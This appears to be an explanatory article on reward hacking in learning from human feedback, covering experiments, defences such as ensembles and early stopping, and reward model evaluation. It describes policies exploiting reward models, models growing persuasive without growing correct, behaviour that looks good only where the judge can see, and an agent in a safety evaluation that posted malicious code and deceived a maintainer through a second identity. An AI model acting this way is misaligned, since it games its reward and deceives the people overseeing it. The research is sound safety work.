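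To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons $M$ grew from 600 to 300,000, the best gold score rose almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fit nearly as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ fit badly. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

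### Rewarding the wrong feature

The feeding robot's reward model incorrectly scored the position of the spoon, a feature that did matter. Reward models can also reward features that only happen to accompany good behaviour. In another of Tien and colleagues' tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target. Its joints moved slightly faster in good recordings than in bad ones, and the arm trained on the learned reward folded up and spun at high speed. It succeeded 10 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when trained on the true reward. Removing joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input helped a great deal.

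Mistakes in the comparisons made policies behave worse without lowering the reward model's test accuracy. A policy trained on a reward model with 99.5 percent accuracy on held-out data behaved worse than one trained on a model with 98.5 percent. Missing information also made behaviour worse. When the reward model for a robot feeding task couldn't detect the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. It succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the model could detect the food.

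Language models can exploit incidental features too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

A reward model can also reward a means as if it were an end. Someone watching the robot may prefer clips that end near the far side of the room because the robot is about to arrive. If the reward model rewards being near the far side, the robot may earn more learned reward by staying there than by arriving. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that this kind of error can persist even with unlimited comparisons. In its three-state example, the reward that best fits the comparisons equals each state's long-term value plus a constant. A policy that maximises this reward has an average true reward of −1, although another policy has a positive average.

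### When the judge is wrong

In all these experiments, a program or a gold model defined the right answer. Human judges add another source of error because they can prefer the wrong behaviour. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this error, and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback can make language models more convincing without making them more correct. This can look like progress. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and judges approve 90 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 65 percent. If training only makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that judges approve 60 percent of them, the approval rate rises to 75 percent while accuracy stays at 50 percent. GPT-4o's sycophantic update also showed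 that an answer can please users without serving them well.

Lang and colleagues (2024) studied judges who see only part of what happened. Suppose the owner doesn't want the robot to drive on the rug, but watches through a camera that doesn't show the rug and assumes the robot stayed off it. Driving over the rug then looks like a fast, clean crossing worth 3, compared with 2 for the detour. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the owner prefers the rug route to the detour 73 percent of the time, and further comparisons make the robot more confident in the wrong reward.

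Lang and colleagues show that training can favour behaviour that looks better than it is, or that wastes effort on looking good. The robot might cross the rug where the camera can't see it, or make a needless detour past the camera to show its wheels are clean.

### Defences

Collecting fresh feedback during training lets people judge the behaviour that the learned reward has produced. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score increases by

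$$\beta d\log k$$

Going from one stage to ten adds as much as going from ten to a hundred. They derived this result by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage, and didn't test it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites later research by Wolf and colleagues, in which retraining slowed over-optimisation but helped less each time. Tien and colleagues found that 50 rounds of new comparisons didn't solve the problem, even though each round included the policy's latest behaviour.

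Feedback can also correct a hand-written reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, such repairs have nearly the same limits on regret as an earlier method of learning from comparisons.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy, such as InstructGPT's, keeps the policy closer to behaviour that people have judged. In the lamp example, a penalty weight of 2 gave a better true return than a weight of 0.5. But Gao and colleagues found that the penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Tien and colleagues tried a penalty based on a neural network's estimate of how unfamiliar the behaviour was. Their robots learned to exploit errors in that estimate as well,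 and performed worse than before.

Early stopping takes fewer resources, but developers need a sign that the true score has peaked. They can't use the learned reward for this because it keeps rising, so they need people to judge samples from the policy during training, or a rule such as the divergence limit that Aouad and colleagues proposed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) suggests steering training towards broad peaks in the learned reward, because a sharp peak is more likely to be an error.

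Ensembles can detect some errors before they do damage. Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models, but a more cautious method also subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

$$\hat R_{\text{cautious}}(\tau)=\operatorname{mean}_i\hat R_i(\tau)-c\,\operatorname{sd}_i\hat R_i(\tau)$$

Suppose three reward models predict returns of 7, 5 and −3 for the lamp route and 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 for the detour. The lamp route has the higher average, 3 compared with 2, but with $c=1$ its cautious score is −1.3 and the detour's is 1.9, so the robot takes the detour. If all three models had predicted 5 for the lamp route, the ensemble would have made the same mistake as a single model. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which ensembles and cautious estimates reduced the harm, including a 2023 paper whose title says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

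None of these methods corrects a preference that the judge reports wrongly. Depth cues solved the problem with the robot hand, but a judge may need more help with a long proof or a large program. Leike and colleagues proposed training AI assistants to help people evaluate other AI systems. Gao and colleagues describe this as a way to reduce the judge's errors, though they note its theoretical limits.

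The learning system can also account for what the judge could see. If the camera didn't show the rug, the system can treat the owner's choice as evidence about speed alone. Lang and colleagues prove that this correction can recover the right reward in some cases, but in others the feedback leaves an ambiguity that no method can remove.

### Testing a reward model before using it

Researchers can compare two reward functions without training a policy on either. A measure called EPIC first removes differences due to potential-based shaping, then calculates

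$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of steps. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In simulations, the true reward can serve as the reference. Without a true reward, EPIC can only show how much two learned rewards disagree.

Which of two reward models is closer to the true reward can depend on the steps used to measure the distance. Tien and colleagues compared reward models trained on perfect and noisy labels. On the recordings used for reward learning, the model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.136 compared with 0.165. On the behaviour that reinforcement learning produced, it was further away, at 0.164 compared with 0.130.

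Reward models for language models are usually tested by their accuracy on a benchmark such as RewardBench 2, which measures how often they score the preferred answer above the rejected ones. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested how well accuracy predicts the results of training. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and improvement in the true reward was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. Metz and colleagues found a similarly poor match between reward agreement and performance across six feedback types.

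A reward model's accuracy predicts training results poorly, partly because it counts every mistake equally. Suppose a policy's answers have an average predicted reward of 0.5, and the reward model gives a good answer 0.2 and a bad one 0.3. The ranking is wrong, but training generally makes both answers less likely, so the mistake may do little harm. Underrating a mediocre answer that the policy often gives can even help, by stopping training from getting stuck there. Shang and colleagues therefore proposed an accuracy score that ignores mistakes when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. This score usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy did, though still not well.

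Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50 ranks them correctly but provides only a weak training signal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the scores of a policy's likely answers have low variance. In their theorem, a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum training time about ten times as long. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be slower than training with an inaccurate one. Because the variance depends on the policy, the best reward model for one language model may not be the best for another.

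### How serious the problem is

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on comparisons and recently joined OpenAI's board, warned in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was speaking at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). Field reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton called reinforcement learning from human feedback a temporary fix, because it trains models to get high scores instead of teaching them to help people. Field adds that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex.

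Christiano's main example came from a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude. To complete a challenge, an agent posted malicious code on GitHub, then created a second identity to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The agent deceived a person, but the example doesn't show a policy exploiting a reward model trained on human feedback.

Automatic graders can fail without any error in reward learning. Shang and colleagues note that the unit tests behind verifiable rewards for code are incomplete, and that graders for mathematics can misread an answer or overlook a faulty step. When a model exploits a weak test, the fault is in the test program. Better tests could fix that, but they wouldn't correct a reward model that had learned to give apologies high scores.

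Christiano gives his view in more detail in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same month. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

Other research treats over-optimisation as something developers can measure and limit. Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for how far to train with a given amount of feedback, and Shang and colleagues show that many reward errors are harmless. Both groups worked with policies of at most 4 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had already warned that their scaling laws might stop holding once a policy is capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.
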